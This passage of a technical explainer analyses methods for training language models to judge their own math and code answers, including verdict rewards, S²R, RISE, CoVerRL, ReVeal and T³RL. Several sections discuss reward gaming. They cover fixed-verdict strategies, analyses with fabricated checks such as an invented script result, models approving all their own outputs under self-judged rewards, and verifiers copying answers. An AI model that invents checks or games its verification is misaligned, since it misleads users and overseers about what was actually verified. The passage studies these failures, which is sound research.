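3. The model reads the question and its own solution, writes an analysis, and ends with a verdict, *v* = 1 for "correct" or *v* = 0 for "incorrect".
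4. An algorithm adjusts the model so that responses with higher rewards become more likely.

In their simplest form, the rewards are

*r*(solution) = *c*

*r*(verdict) = 1 if *v* = *c*, and 0 otherwise.

If the model counts 53 integers and the reference answer is 47, its solution gets a reward of 0, but it gets a reward of 1 for judging that solution "incorrect". After training, the model judges its answers without the reference.

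A common algorithm for the last step is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes several responses to the same prompt, and each response receives an *advantage*

*A* = (*r* − *m*) / *s*,

where *m* is the group's average reward and *s* its standard deviation. Suppose the model judges the answer 53 eight times and is right five times. The right verdicts have an advantage of about 0.77 and the wrong ones about −1.29, so training makes the first kind more likely and the second less. If all eight verdicts agree, they teach the model nothing.

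The program that compares answers can be wrong. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) tested such programs on pairs of answers that were equivalent by construction. One program wrongly rejected 4.8% of the pairs, and another made no wrong judgements but returned no verdict on 12.7%. If a program rejects ½ because the reference answer is 0.5, the model loses both the reward for a correct solution and the reward for accurately judging it correct.

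### Eighty correct answers and twenty wrong ones

A reward for accurate verdicts can favour a model that doesn't check its answers. Suppose 80 of a model's 100 solutions are correct. If it labels every solution correct, its verdicts are 80% accurate, but it catches no errors. The table compares this approach with a verifier that accepts 80% of correct solutions and rejects 75% of wrong ones.

| | 80 correct, 20 wrong | 50 correct, 50 wrong |
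|---|---|---|
| Always says "correct" | 80% | 50% |
| Accepts 80% of correct answers, rejects 75% of wrong ones | 79% | 77.5% |

With the uneven mix, the second verifier earns slightly less reward, although it catches 15 of the 20 errors. In general, if a share *b* of the answers is correct, and a verifier accepts correct answers at rate *q* and rejects wrong ones at rate *s*, it beats the habit of always saying "correct" only if

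(1 − *b*)*s* > *b*(1 − *q*).

When 80% of the answers are right and 20% are wrong, a model must reject wrong answers at more than four times the rate it rejects right ones to judge more accurately than it would by accepting every answer. If right and wrong answers are equally common, it only has to reject wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones.

*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* balances the solutions a model judges during training, choosing equal numbers of correct and wrong ones. It does this because most solutions are wrong early in training and most are correct later, so the verdict that is right most often would otherwise change from "wrong" to "correct". Balancing doesn't change the mix of answers the model gives after training. If most of those answers are correct, a model trained this way may judge them less accurately than one that always outputs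 "correct", while being far more useful for finding errors.

The paper's main experiments don't include a run without balancing. *CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports a related failure in training that used majority votes instead of reference answers to label solutions. Without balancing, the comparison method learned to reject nearly everything, and its final answer accuracy fell from about 45% to almost zero. The paper suggests that the model learned mainly from solutions labelled wrong because they varied much more than those labelled correct. The CoVerRL method avoided the collapse, but it used both balanced batches and a different training algorithm, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

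### Re-solving or confirming

In *S²R*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models to alternate between solving and checking. The model tries again if the check ends in "incorrect" and stops if it ends in "correct". The researchers used three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

The researchers first used MATH500 to compare re-solving with confirmative verification, which checks the answer without re-solving. Confirmative checks were hard for models to produce. When the researchers asked four models for checks in the ordinary way, only 26–37 out of 100 were confirmative. Telling the models not to re-solve raised this to 44–61.

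The table shows how each kind of check performed on first answers.

| Model | Kind of check | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Re-solving | 87.3% | 67.0% | 77.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Confirming | 77.3% | 78.2% | 77.7% |
| Qwen2-7B | Re-solving | 90.2% | 67.4% | 78.8% |
| Qwen2-7B | Confirming | 76.2% | 70.1% | 73.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Re-solving | 91.2% | 56.7% | 73.9% |
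| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Confirming | 82.8% | 68.0% | 75.4% |

Confirming caught more errors than re-solving in all three models but rejected more right answers. Verdict accuracy on an equal mix of right and wrong answers (last column) was slightly higher with confirming for two models and clearly higher with re-solving for Qwen2-7B. Ma and colleagues chose confirming for all their later experiments, arguing that it depends less on the earlier solution.

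Over all checks, including those of later attempts, re-solving had higher verdict accuracy than confirming (73–80% against 58–66%). For every model, confirming's overall accuracy is lower than both of its rates on first answers, so its checks of later attempts must have been much less accurate.

Training began with examples for the models to imitate. Each base model wrote five solutions to every problem in the MATH training set. GPT-4 wrote confirmative checks of these solutions, GPT-4o polished the checks, and the researchers discarded any check whose verdict was wrong. They then joined up to four attempts into one response, using more attempts for problems the model usually got wrong and always ending with a correct one. After wrong attempts, they inserted "Wait, let me recheck my solution" before the check. Because the phrase is part of the format, it is not evidence of how thorough the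 check is.

After imitating between 3,111 and 4,614 of these examples, each model went through reinforcement learning on about 10,000 problems. The researchers compared two rewards:

- The *outcome-level* reward gives the whole response +1 if its last solution is correct and −1 otherwise.
- The *process-level* reward gives each solution +1 or −1 for being right or wrong, and each check +1 or −1 depending on whether its verdict matches the reference comparison.

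Only the process-level reward pays directly for accurate verdicts. The table gives average answer accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | After the examples | With outcome-level reward | With process-level reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.6% | 36.7% | 40.3% | 38.2% |
| Qwen2-7B | 35.3% | 42.4% | 44.1% | 44.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 35.6% | 59.3% | 62.4% | 62.0% |

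The large jump for Qwen2.5-Math-7B is weak evidence for self-verification. Its accuracy on MATH500 rose from 51.0% to 81.6% after training on the initial examples, but it reached 80.2% when trained on the same number of long reasoning traces from another model, QwQ-32B-Preview, so most of the gain evidently doesn't depend on the format of the initial examples. Reinforcement learning after the initial training added 1.5 to 3.6 points to the averages.

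In tests on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, both rewards improved verdict accuracy. The process-level reward improved it more, but the outcome-level reward more consistently increased the share of wrong answers that the model caught. This is probably because the outcome-level reward penalizes missed errors more heavily than false alarms, while the process-level reward treats the two mistakes alike. Under the outcome-level reward, a response that wrongly accepts an answer ends there and always earns −1, but if the model wrongly rejects an answer, it tries again and may still finish with a correct solution.

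### Solving and judging in the same update

Liu and colleagues' method, RISE, skips the imitation stage and trains the model to solve problems and judge its own answers together from the start. They trained base versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on 8,523 of the harder MATH problems. A comparison run, Zero-RL, used the same settings but rewarded only solving.

In each round, the model writes solutions and the software scores them 1 for a correct answer in the required box, −0.5 for a wrong answer in the box, and −1 for a missing box. The software turns some of these solutions into new prompts that explain the scoring rules and ask the model to predict the score. The reward for judging depends on whether the prediction matches the software's score. A single update trains the model on both the solutions and the judgments.

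This training, described earlier, made the 7-billion-parameter model much better at judging its answers but barely better at solving problems. The gain in judging is less impressive when compared with what the model would have scored by giving the same verdict on every answer in a benchmark, whichever verdict was more often right. The last column below shows that score.

| Benchmark | Answers correct | RISE's verdict accuracy | Best fixed verdict |
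|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 74.8% | 83.8% | 74.8% ("correct") |
| AMC 2023 | 55.9% | 72.5% | 55.9% ("correct") |
| OlympiadBench | 36.7% | 65.9% | 63.3% ("incorrect") |
| Minerva Math | 34.6% | 48.6% | 65.4% ("incorrect") |
| AIME 2024 | 12.5% | 75.0% | 87.5% ("incorrect") |
| Average | 42.9% | 69.2% | 69.4% |

The fixed rule matches the trained model on average, although it requires knowing in advance which benchmarks are hard and would do slightly worse if some answers lacked a box. The Zero-RL model's verdict accuracy was only a few points above its answer accuracy on most benchmarks, as would happen if it labeled nearly every answer correct. Part of what RISE trained the model to do may therefore be to label answers incorrect more often on hard problems.

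The verdicts do contain some information about individual answers. When Liu and colleagues used them to weight a vote among four solutions, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose by 1.9 points over an ordinary vote. Giving every solution the same verdict would have left the vote unchanged. The gain for the 3-billion-parameter model was only 0.2 points.

When the model practised judging solutions written by the finished Zero-RL model instead of fresh ones of its own, its answer accuracy was about the same but its verdicts were much less accurate, perhaps because the mistakes it practised on were unlike its own. Verdict accuracy kept rising as the researchers increased the number of judging exercises from an eighth of the solving batch to its full size, while answer accuracy rose, dipped slightly and rose again.

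Liu and colleagues also examined whether the training changed how the models solve problems. They searched the models' solutions for words such as "verify" and "recheck". For the largest model, the share of solutions containing such words rose from 5.45% to 6.50%, and the average accuracy of those solutions rose from 26.7% to 33.2%.

Nearly all of that 6.5-point rise comes from AMC 2023, which has only 40 problems. The percentages there correspond to 2 correct solutions out of 23 for Zero-RL and 10 out of 26 for RISE. The keyword search also doesn't distinguish real checks from superficial ones, so its results are weak evidence that the model checks its work better while solving.

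### Training only to judge

*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* tests whether a model can get better at solving problems without being rewarded for solving them. The researchers trained three Qwen2.5-Instruct models for 1,000 steps on a public set of mathematics problems. One version of each model earned rewards only for correct solutions, and another only for correct verdicts on its own solutions. For the second version, they discarded malformed solutions and questions that the model never solved, drew the remaining solutions from many questions, and balanced each batch.

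They also tried three ways of combining the rewards. The table shows average answer accuracy on six benchmarks.

| Rewarded task | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving only | 20.2% | 28.5% | 38.9% |
| Judging only | 21.7% | 29.5% | 38.4% |
| Both in every step | 21.1% | 28.5% | 37.2% |
| Judging first, then solving | 21.6% | 29.1% | 38.7% |
| Alternating phases | 22.7% | 29.4% | 40.3% |

Training a model only to judge answers worked about as well as training it only to solve problems, and the resulting solutions were much shorter. The 7-billion-parameter model trained only to judge used an average of 1,152 tokens, compared with 4,458 for the solving-only model. It scored 3.8 points higher than the solving-only model on MATH500 but 6.4 points lower on AIME 2025.

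Matching the solving-only model is sometimes a weak test, because training to solve hardly helped the smallest model. With majority voting on MATH500, that model scored 52.2% before training, 54.2% after training to solve and 55.2% after training to judge.

The researchers think that a model trained to judge learns to notice likely errors and to check only when necessary. To test this, they had GPT-4.1 insert mistakes into partial solutions to 1,545 problems, then asked models to continue from there. The model trained to judge reached the right answer significantly more often than the untrained model or the one trained to solve. This test is closer to real error correction than an ordinary benchmark, but it measures only whether the final answer is right, not whether the model found the mistake or solved the problem again.

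Rewarding a model for judging answers correctly may also reward it for solving the problem. A model that has to judge the answer 53 can count the integers again, get 47 and answer "incorrect". Its verdict is then right because it solved the problem, and training makes that solution more likely. This explanation is plausible because Ma and colleagues found that models usually check answers by solving the problem again.

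Judging and solving in separate phases gave the best average score for two of the three models. Using both rewards in every step, as RISE does, lowered the largest model's score by 1.7 points compared with solving alone, whereas RISE reported a 1.2-point gain for a model of the same size. These differences are small and come from single experiments with different training data, so they don't settle which arrangement is better. Judging also takes extra computation.

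### A right verdict from an invented check

All these rewards depend on the verdict and ignore the analysis before it. Suppose the model writes three analyses of the answer 53:

- "The sum counts multiples of 15 twice, so the answer should be 47. Incorrect."
- "I ran a script and it returned 45. Incorrect."
- "Incorrect."

The second contains a fabricated check with the wrong result, and the third contains no check, but all three earn the full reward. GRPO applies the same advantage to every token in a response, so if other responses in the group called 53 correct, training makes all three of these more likely, including the sentence about the script. Training discourages invented checks only if they lead to wrong verdicts more often than the alternatives do.

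RISE's published example of an analysis shows that a model may need little checking to reach a verdict. Judging a solution to an AIME geometry problem, the 7-billion-parameter model wrote that the angle bisector theorem "is applied incorrectly", that a length "is calculated incorrectly", and that a third step was also wrong. It never gave a correct value or named the faulty line. The model could write much the same about almost any solution involving a triangle, and since 87.5% of its AIME answers were wrong, a verdict of "incorrect" would usually be right.

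The three papers report the accuracy of answers and verdicts, but none counts fabricated checks or measures how often a correct verdict came with a correct analysis. The closest evidence comes from other settings. In the small experiment by Liu, Rao and colleagues described earlier, GPT-4o-mini identified the actual error in only about a quarter of its correct rejections.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examined the reasoning of models that judged debates between a proposer and a critic. The judges reached some verdicts through what the paper calls shortcuts, such as restating a debater's claim as if that verified it, or writing a few words without showing any work. The judge gpt-oss took such shortcuts when it had opening statements from both sides, even when its verdict was correct. The paper notes that a fabricated code trace can easily look plausible to a reviewer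 who doesn't run the code. These models judged other models' claims, so the study doesn't measure how rewarding accurate verdicts affects self-verification.

Pan and colleagues found that a model can stop writing out its analysis during training. When they removed the extended reasoning that Qwen3-1.7B normally writes before a verdict, its average response shrank from over 500 tokens to almost none within 100 training steps, leaving little more than "The answer is correct" or "The answer is wrong". With extended reasoning, the model kept writing analyses and its verdicts were considerably more accurate. The reward therefore doesn't require analysis, but it can encourage it when it improves the verdict.

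The prompt in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) instructs the model to reject a solution only for a specific error that changes the answer, and to accept it in ambiguous cases "rather than hallucinating an error". This should reduce invented faults, but it also makes the model more likely to accept wrong answers. A reward for the analysis itself would have to depend on more than the verdict, such as a test that actually ran or a check that the named faults are real.

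### Training without reference answers

Reference answers are expensive or unavailable for many questions. Pan and colleagues' method, CoVerRL, replaces them with a vote. The model writes 32 solutions to a question, and the most common answer becomes the provisional reference. The model then judges up to eight of the solutions that gave this answer. If it accepts more than half, the question stays in the training set. The target verdict is "correct" for these judgements and "incorrect" for an equal number of judgements of the least common answer.

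If most of the 32 solutions omit the same subtraction, the vote picks 53, and training would punish an accurate verdict of "incorrect". The filter prevents this only if the model already rejects 53 often enough. In an earlier method that relied on votes alone, the share of accurate rewards fell from about 95% to 80% as the solutions became more uniform. With CoVerRL, the share stayed above 90%.

After the model had a chance to correct itself, CoVerRL's average answer accuracy was 4.7 to 5.9 points higher than with votes alone. Qwen2.5-7B's verdict accuracy on MATH500 rose from 54.0% to 86.5%. During training, the share of wrong majority answers that Qwen3-1.7B filtered out rose from about 22% to nearly 50%, while it discarded only about 5% of the correct ones.

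*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) studied a riskier arrangement in which the model's own verdicts determine its reward. Each request has several requirements, such as a length limit and a forbidden word. The model judges whether its response meets each one, and the reward is the share it approves. The model can therefore raise its reward by approving everything. In a run without safeguards, accuracy on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps while the measured reward improved.

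A reward for matching a reference doesn't have this problem, because the model loses the reward when it approves a wrong answer. Dash and colleagues restored some outside control by training the model on judgements with known labels and penalizing it for approving answers too often. They found such measures essential to preventing the collapse.

### Harder problems and other subjects

Most of this training uses school and competition mathematics, and the evidence for other subjects is mainly about how well models answer rather than how well they judge their answers. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics, then tested it on four other kinds of task.

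| Test | Before training | After the examples | With outcome-level reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO (logic) | 37.9% | 58.1% | 61.6% |
| CRUXEval (predicting what code returns) | 40.8% | 48.0% | 50.9% |
| StrategyQA (general knowledge in several steps) | 61.1% | 88.7% | 90.8% |
| MMLU-Pro, science and technology | 46.0% | 49.8% | 50.0% |

The initial examples account for most of the gains. They may have incidentally taught general skills that the base model lacked, such as following the format of a question. Ma and colleagues show cases of the model checking itself on these tasks, but the scores measure only its answers, not whether its verdicts became more accurate.

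Training a model to judge its own mathematics solutions also improves its judgment of other models' solutions, though some models gain more than others. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, this training raised the smallest model's accuracy in judging a DeepSeek model's solutions from 45.6% to 62.3%. The 7-billion-parameter model improved from 64.5% to 69.5%, but it reached 68.8% when trained only to solve problems.

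Harder problems are a tougher test of this training, partly because the model gets few right answers to learn from. The paper filters out every question that the model fails on all attempts, so the model never practises judging solutions to the problems furthest beyond its ability. Users may most need a reliable verdict on these problems.

Pan and colleagues ran the most direct test outside mathematics, on the graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond. After training, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B's verdicts on its own answers rose from 35.7% to 58.4%, but Llama-3.2-3B's fell from 56.9% to 55.2%. The trained Qwen model answered only about 36% of these questions correctly on its first attempt, so calling every answer wrong would have been right about 64% of the time. On AIME 2024, the same rule would have been right about 85% of the time, compared with 58.8% for the model's verdicts.

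## What changes when training rewards checks that were actually run?

If training rewards only accurate verdicts, a model can earn the reward by citing a script that never ran. Two methods from 2026 use output from real program runs in training. ReVeal rewards a model for writing valid tests of its own code. T³RL runs programs to help decide which answer to treat as correct when no reference answer exists.

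### One turn of ReVeal

In *ReVeal*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a single model to solve programming problems and test its own solutions. In each turn, the model writes a program, reasons about how the program might fail, and writes test cases, each with an input and an expected output. The harness runs the program on those inputs and adds the actual outputs to the model's context, marking each test as passed or failed. The model can revise its program in the next turn.

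In the paper's example, the task is to match soldiers with vests that fit them. One test expected the output "3 2", but the model's program printed "3 1". The model traced the mismatch to how the program tracked the vests, rewrote that part, and passed the test.

The training algorithm does not teach the model to imitate the harness's feedback. Jin and colleagues give stability as the reason, but this choice may also help with honesty, because imitating the feedback would give the model practice at inventing tool output.

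The model's tests can be wrong too. Each training problem comes with a program known to be correct, which the paper calls a golden solution, and the harness runs every test on it first. If the golden solution's output differs from the test's expected output, the harness returns "Wrong test case" to the model and doesn't use that test on the model's program. After training there is no golden solution, so the harness runs every test on the model's program, including the wrong ones.

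Suppose the task is to write a function that counts the integers from 1 to *n* divisible by 3 or by 5. The model's first program returns `n // 3 + n // 5`, which omits the subtraction, and the model writes three tests:

| *n* | Expected by the model | Golden solution | Model's program | Feedback in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 | Passed |
| 15 | 7 | 7 | 8 | Failed |
| 100 | 53 | 47 | Not run | Wrong test case |

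The second test exposes the error, and in the next turn the model subtracts `n // 15`. The third test contains the same error as the faulty program. After training, the harness would run this test, and the faulty program would pass while the corrected one would fail.

### Three rewards and who receives them

ReVeal combines three rewards:

- The *outcome reward* is 1 for a correctly formatted response or −1 for a badly formatted one, plus five times the share of the problem's own tests that the final program passes.
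- The *generation reward* is that share for the first program. For later programs, it is the change from the previous one.
- The *verification reward* is the share of the model's tests that the golden solution passes.

In the example, suppose the problem's own tests use *n* = 10, 14, 15 and 100. The first program passes two of these tests and the corrected program passes all four. The outcome reward is 1 + 5 × 1 = 6. If the generation reward counts pass rates from 0 to 1, each program earns 0.5. The tests earn 2/3.

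Text from every turn gets credit for the outcome. The verification reward goes only to the turn in which the model wrote the tests. Each generation reward goes to the program that earned it and to the tests just before that program:

| Text | Outcome | Other rewards | Total credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First program | 6 | 0.5 | 6.5 |
| Its tests | 6 | 2/3 + 0.5 | about 7.17 |
| Corrected program | 6 | 0.5 | 6.5 |

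A second network, the critic, predicts the credit at each point in the response. Training makes text more likely if its credit exceeds the prediction and less likely if it falls short.

Jin and colleagues designed this division because a wrong program followed by good tests would earn extra reward if the verification reward also reached the earlier program. Rewarding accurate verdicts would be even riskier, because the model could learn to write bad programs that are easy to judge incorrect.

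### Gains from further turns

Jin and colleagues started from DAPO-Qwen-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model already trained on mathematics. They trained it on 11,151 programming problems with at most three turns each, then tested it with up to 25 turns on two sets of problems. The comparison model was rewarded only for correct programs and had one attempt per problem, without tools.

| Model | LiveCodeBench V6 | CodeContests |
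|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 31.1% | 18.5% |
| Comparison model | 32.8% | 21.0% |
| ReVeal, 1 turn | 34.8% | 22.3% |
| ReVeal, 5 turns | 37.2% | 28.1% |
| ReVeal, 8 turns | 37.7% | 30.4% |
| ReVeal, 25 turns | 38.7% | 33.6% |

At 25 turns, ReVeal leads the comparison model by 5.9 percentage points on LiveCodeBench and 12.6 on CodeContests, but uses far more computation. With one turn each, its leads shrink to 2.0 and 1.3 points. Without ReVeal's training, extra turns had mixed results. When the original model could also write tests and revise its programs, its accuracy on LiveCodeBench rose from 28.4% after one turn to 32.8% after five, then slipped to 31.8% after eight. Under the same conditions, the comparison model scored 33.4% after one turn and 33.0% after eight.

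The paper reports that over 25 turns the model fixed 7.5% of its initially wrong LiveCodeBench solutions and broke none of the correct ones. These figures don't quite match the table, since they would raise accuracy from 34.8% to 39.7%, but they suggest that far fewer correct answers were made wrong than in the prompted reviews of 2023.

Further experiments show how much the verification reward itself contributed:

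| Rewards used | LiveCodeBench, 1 turn | LiveCodeBench, 8 turns | CodeContests, 1 turn | CodeContests, 8 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 32.7% | 36.1% | 20.0% | 27.4% |
| Outcome and verification | 32.3% | 36.8% | 17.3% | 27.8% |
| Outcome and generation | 30.7% | 38.0% | 17.2% | 28.2% |
| All three | 34.8% | 37.7% | 22.3% | 30.4% |

Removing only the verification reward made almost no difference on LiveCodeBench after eight turns (38.0% against 37.7%) but lowered the CodeContests score by 2.2 points. Without that reward, the tests still earned credit when the next program improved. The version trained with only the outcome reward ran its tests and learned from their results without any separate reward for them. It did much better than the comparison model, so a large part of ReVeal's advantage comes from practising with real test results.

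Jin and colleagues also split the work between the trained model and the original one. With eight turns on LiveCodeBench, the trained model scored 36.8% when the original model wrote its tests and 37.7% when it wrote its own. The original model scored 31.8% with its own tests and 33.8% with the trained model's. Training therefore added about 1 to 2 points through better tests and 4 to 5 through better programs.

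These figures all measure the accuracy of answers. The tests also became more valid, and the share that agreed with the golden solution rose from about 50% early in training to nearly 88%. Some of this improvement may come from copying, because the prompt tells the model to reuse any sample tests in the problem description.

Even with 88% of tests valid, false alarms could be common. If each test has an independent 12% chance of being wrong, about 40% of sets of four contain at least one wrong test. Errors may cluster in the same sets, which would lower that figure. Since ReVeal reportedly broke almost no correct programs, the trained model may also have learned to question a failed test before changing its code.

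### When the popular answer is wrong

ReVeal needs a golden solution for every training problem, whereas PRIME-RL's *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning) needs no reference answers. Like CoVerRL, it takes the model's most common answer as a provisional reference, but it has no filter for cases where that answer is wrong. If most solutions make the same mistake, training rewards that mistake, and the wrong answer becomes even more common in the next round.

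*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) presents T³RL, which uses executed programs to correct such votes. For each solution, a verifier model reads the question and the solution and writes a short Python program. The verifier is instructed to recompute the answer from the question without assuming that the solution is right, although it may borrow the solution's method. A code interpreter runs the program, and the solution counts as verified if the output matches the solution's answer.

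Each unverified solution gets one vote and each verified solution gets *ω* votes, where *ω* is a fixed number such as 5. The answer with the most votes becomes the provisional reference.

Suppose a model answers the counting question ten times and *ω* is 5:

| Answer | Solutions | Verified | Ordinary votes | Weighted votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 5 + 5 = 10 |
| 47 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 + 10 = 11 |
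| 46 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Ordinary voting would reward the six solutions that gave 53. The weighted vote rewards all three that gave 47, including the unverified one, but not the verified solution that gave 53. With *ω* = 2, 53 would still win by 7 votes to 5. With the original weight, 53 would win by 14 votes to 11 if the verifier had wrongly confirmed a second solution with that answer.

More generally, suppose *n* solutions give the right answer and *m* give the most popular wrong one. If the verifier confirms right solutions at rate *q* and wrong ones at rate *f*, the right answer gets more votes on average when

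*n*(1 + (*ω* − 1)*q*) > *m*(1 + (*ω* − 1)*f*).

With *ω* = 5, *q* = 0.5 and *f* = 0.1, the right answer can win with slightly less than half as many solutions as the wrong one. If *q* and *f* are equal, the weights give the right answer no advantage.

### Relative gains and percentage points

Liao and colleagues trained five models with 1 to 4 billion parameters on each benchmark's questions, without the reference answers, and then tested them on the same questions. The table compares ordinary majority-vote training with T³RL.

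| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.8% → 20.8% | 48.9% → 50.9% | 73.0% → 74.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 3.5% → 4.1% | 28.6% → 30.7% | 63.2% → 65.0% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 36.4% → 40.0% | 71.7% → 74.2% | 88.4% → 89.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 7.5% → 8.3% | 16.9% → 19.9% | 40.0% → 42.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 13.3% → 17.1% | 31.3% → 34.2% | 61.6% → 63.3% |

T³RL did better in all 15 comparisons. The gains were 0.6 to 5.0 percentage points on AIME 2024, 2.0 to 3.0 on AMC and 1.1 to 2.2 on MATH-500. The paper's headline figure of 31.6% is the relative gain from 15.8% to 20.8% on AIME 2024, a rise of 5.0 points. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so this amounts to one or two more correct answers. The 17.1% relative gain of Qwen-2.5-1.5B is a rise of 0.6 points.

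Many of the individual differences are smaller than the variation between runs, so their consistent direction is better evidence than any single difference. The gains also carried over to benchmarks not used in training: when Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B was trained on one benchmark and tested on the other two, T³RL beat majority-vote training by 2.5 to 3.9 points.

Liao and colleagues measured the effect of code execution separately. For Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B on AIME 2024, a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier that judged solutions in text alone raised accuracy from 15.8% to 18.3%, and adding code execution raised it to 20.8%. A 7-billion-parameter verifier raised accuracy to 20.0% with text alone and 21.7% with execution. Execution accounted for half of the total gain with the smaller verifier and less than a third with the larger one.

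To test whether the gains came from the verifier's knowledge, they also had each model act as its own verifier. Two of the three models kept nearly all of their gains on AIME 2024. The third, Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B, reached 16.7%, compared with 20.8% when Qwen-2.5-Coder-1.5B wrote the programs. The coding model scores 1.7% on AIME by itself, so it probably contributed skill at writing programs rather than knowledge of the answers. But the largest gain on the three mathematics benchmarks still depended mostly on help from another model.

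Liao and colleagues also tried T³RL outside mathematics, on logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The verifier translated solutions into constraints for the solver Z3. Accuracy was 52.1% before training, 48.6% after majority-vote training and 78.5% after T³RL. The puzzles suit a solver unusually well because they had only two characters each and are easy to translate into exact conditions.

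### What stands behind each reward

Both methods reward the model partly on the basis of programs that really ran, but they differ in what makes those programs trustworthy.

| | ReVeal | T³RL |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the reward | The problem's tests and a golden solution | The answer that wins the weighted vote |
| Who writes the check | The model in training | Usually a separate verifier model |
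| What tests the check | The golden solution, during training | Nothing |
| A poor check that can help earn a reward | A valid test too easy to expose the fault | A program that copies the answer or repeats its error |
| Checks after training | The harness runs the model's own tests | None built in |

ReVeal's verification reward measures whether tests are valid, not whether they can find faults. For the counting function, tests with *n* = 1, 2 and 3 would earn the full verification reward, yet the faulty program passes them all. The generation reward should discourage such tests, because they reveal no faults and so are less likely to lead to a better program. But once the model's program passes all of the problem's own tests, its pass rate can't rise, so harder tests earn no extra reward.

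The rise to 88% therefore doesn't show that the tests got better at finding faults. The closest evidence is that the model judged its programs correctly more than 85% of the time when the tests were valid.

The golden solutions and tests can also be flawed. Jin and colleagues dropped problems whose golden solution failed the tests, but this does not remove tests too weak to reject a wrong program. They acknowledge that an inefficient program can pass and count as correct. In *Code-R1*, a separate project that trains models with rewards for code, ganler reports that wrong programs that pass as correct confuse the model during training.

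T³RL has no golden solution to catch a mistaken check, and its verifier, Qwen-2.5-Coder-1.5B, judged solutions with only about 73–75% accuracy. Weighted voting tolerates some of these errors because unverified solutions keep their votes. Giving verified solutions a finite weight above 1 generally helped, while counting only verified solutions was less reliable.

A very weak verifier made training worse. With a 0.5-billion-parameter verifier, a model of the same size scored 32.0% on MATH-500, compared with 34.6% after ordinary majority-vote training. Some of the verifier's programs didn't run. Others ran but tested nothing. One repeated the solution's reasoning in comments and ended with `print(1)`, where 1 was the answer it was supposed to check, so the output would have matched even if that answer was wrong.

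Copying answers this way harms the vote when the verifier copies some answers and fails to run on others, because the extra votes then go to whichever solutions it happened to copy. If it copied every answer, all solutions would get the same weight and the vote would be unchanged.

Neither study counted fabricated checks. In ReVeal, the harness runs the tests and writes the results during both training and use, so the model has less opportunity to invent results, though it could still misreport them to a user. T³RL runs its programs only during training. Afterwards the model answers by itself, and the method does not ensure that it has run a script when it claims to have checked an answer with one.

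## Can a model be trained to find real faults in its own proofs?

Many mathematical problems require a proof instead of a number. A program can't grade a proof written in ordinary language by comparing it with a stored one, because two correct proofs of the same theorem may be very different. A proof assistant can check the proof only after someone has translated it into formal language. Otherwise, a person or a language model has to read it.

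In November 2025, the AI company DeepSeek presented DeepSeekMath-V2, a language model trained to write proofs and to grade them, including its own. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) note that people can find faults in a proof without seeing a reference solution. They therefore trained a model to do the same, then used its judgements to reward another model for writing proofs.

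### Right scores for invented reasons

The researchers collected 17,503 problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website about competition mathematics. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote proofs and revised them several times, and mathematical experts scored a random sample:

- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof;
- 0.5 for a proof with sound logic but minor errors or missing details;
- 0 for a proof with a fatal error or a critical gap.

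The verifier reads a problem and a proof, lists any faults, and predicts the score. If the expert's score is *s* and the verifier's is *s*′, the verifier's reward is

*R*(format) × (1 − |*s*′ − *s*|),

where *R*(format) is 1 if the response follows the required layout and 0 if it doesn't. A verifier that gives 0.5 to a proof that deserves 0 therefore earns half the reward.

Suppose the task is to prove that *n*³ − *n* is a multiple of 6 for every positive integer *n*. A model writes that the values for *n* = 1 to 5 are 0, 6, 24, 60 and 120, which are all multiples of 6, so the statement is true. The statement is indeed true and the values are right, but five cases don't prove it for every *n*, so an expert gives the proof 0. (A valid proof could use the fact that *n*³ − *n* is the product of three consecutive integers, which must include a multiple of 3 and at least one even number.)

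Both of these analyses would earn the verifier the full reward:

- "Five cases do not prove the statement for every *n*. Score: 0."
- "3³ − 3 is 21, not 24. Score: 0."

The second names a fault that doesn't exist, but this reward, like the rewards for verdicts described earlier, ignores the reasons.

In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) show that a simple rule can often judge proofs correctly without checking the mathematics. Their rule called a proof right if the text contained three hyphens in a row and the problem did not contain the word "triangle", and wrong otherwise. On a set of proofs labelled by people, its verdicts matched the labels 65.1% of the time, more often than GPT-4.1's did. The rule worked because language models often got geometry wrong, and because OpenAI's reasoning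 models, which wrote more of the correct proofs, used hyphens to separate sections.

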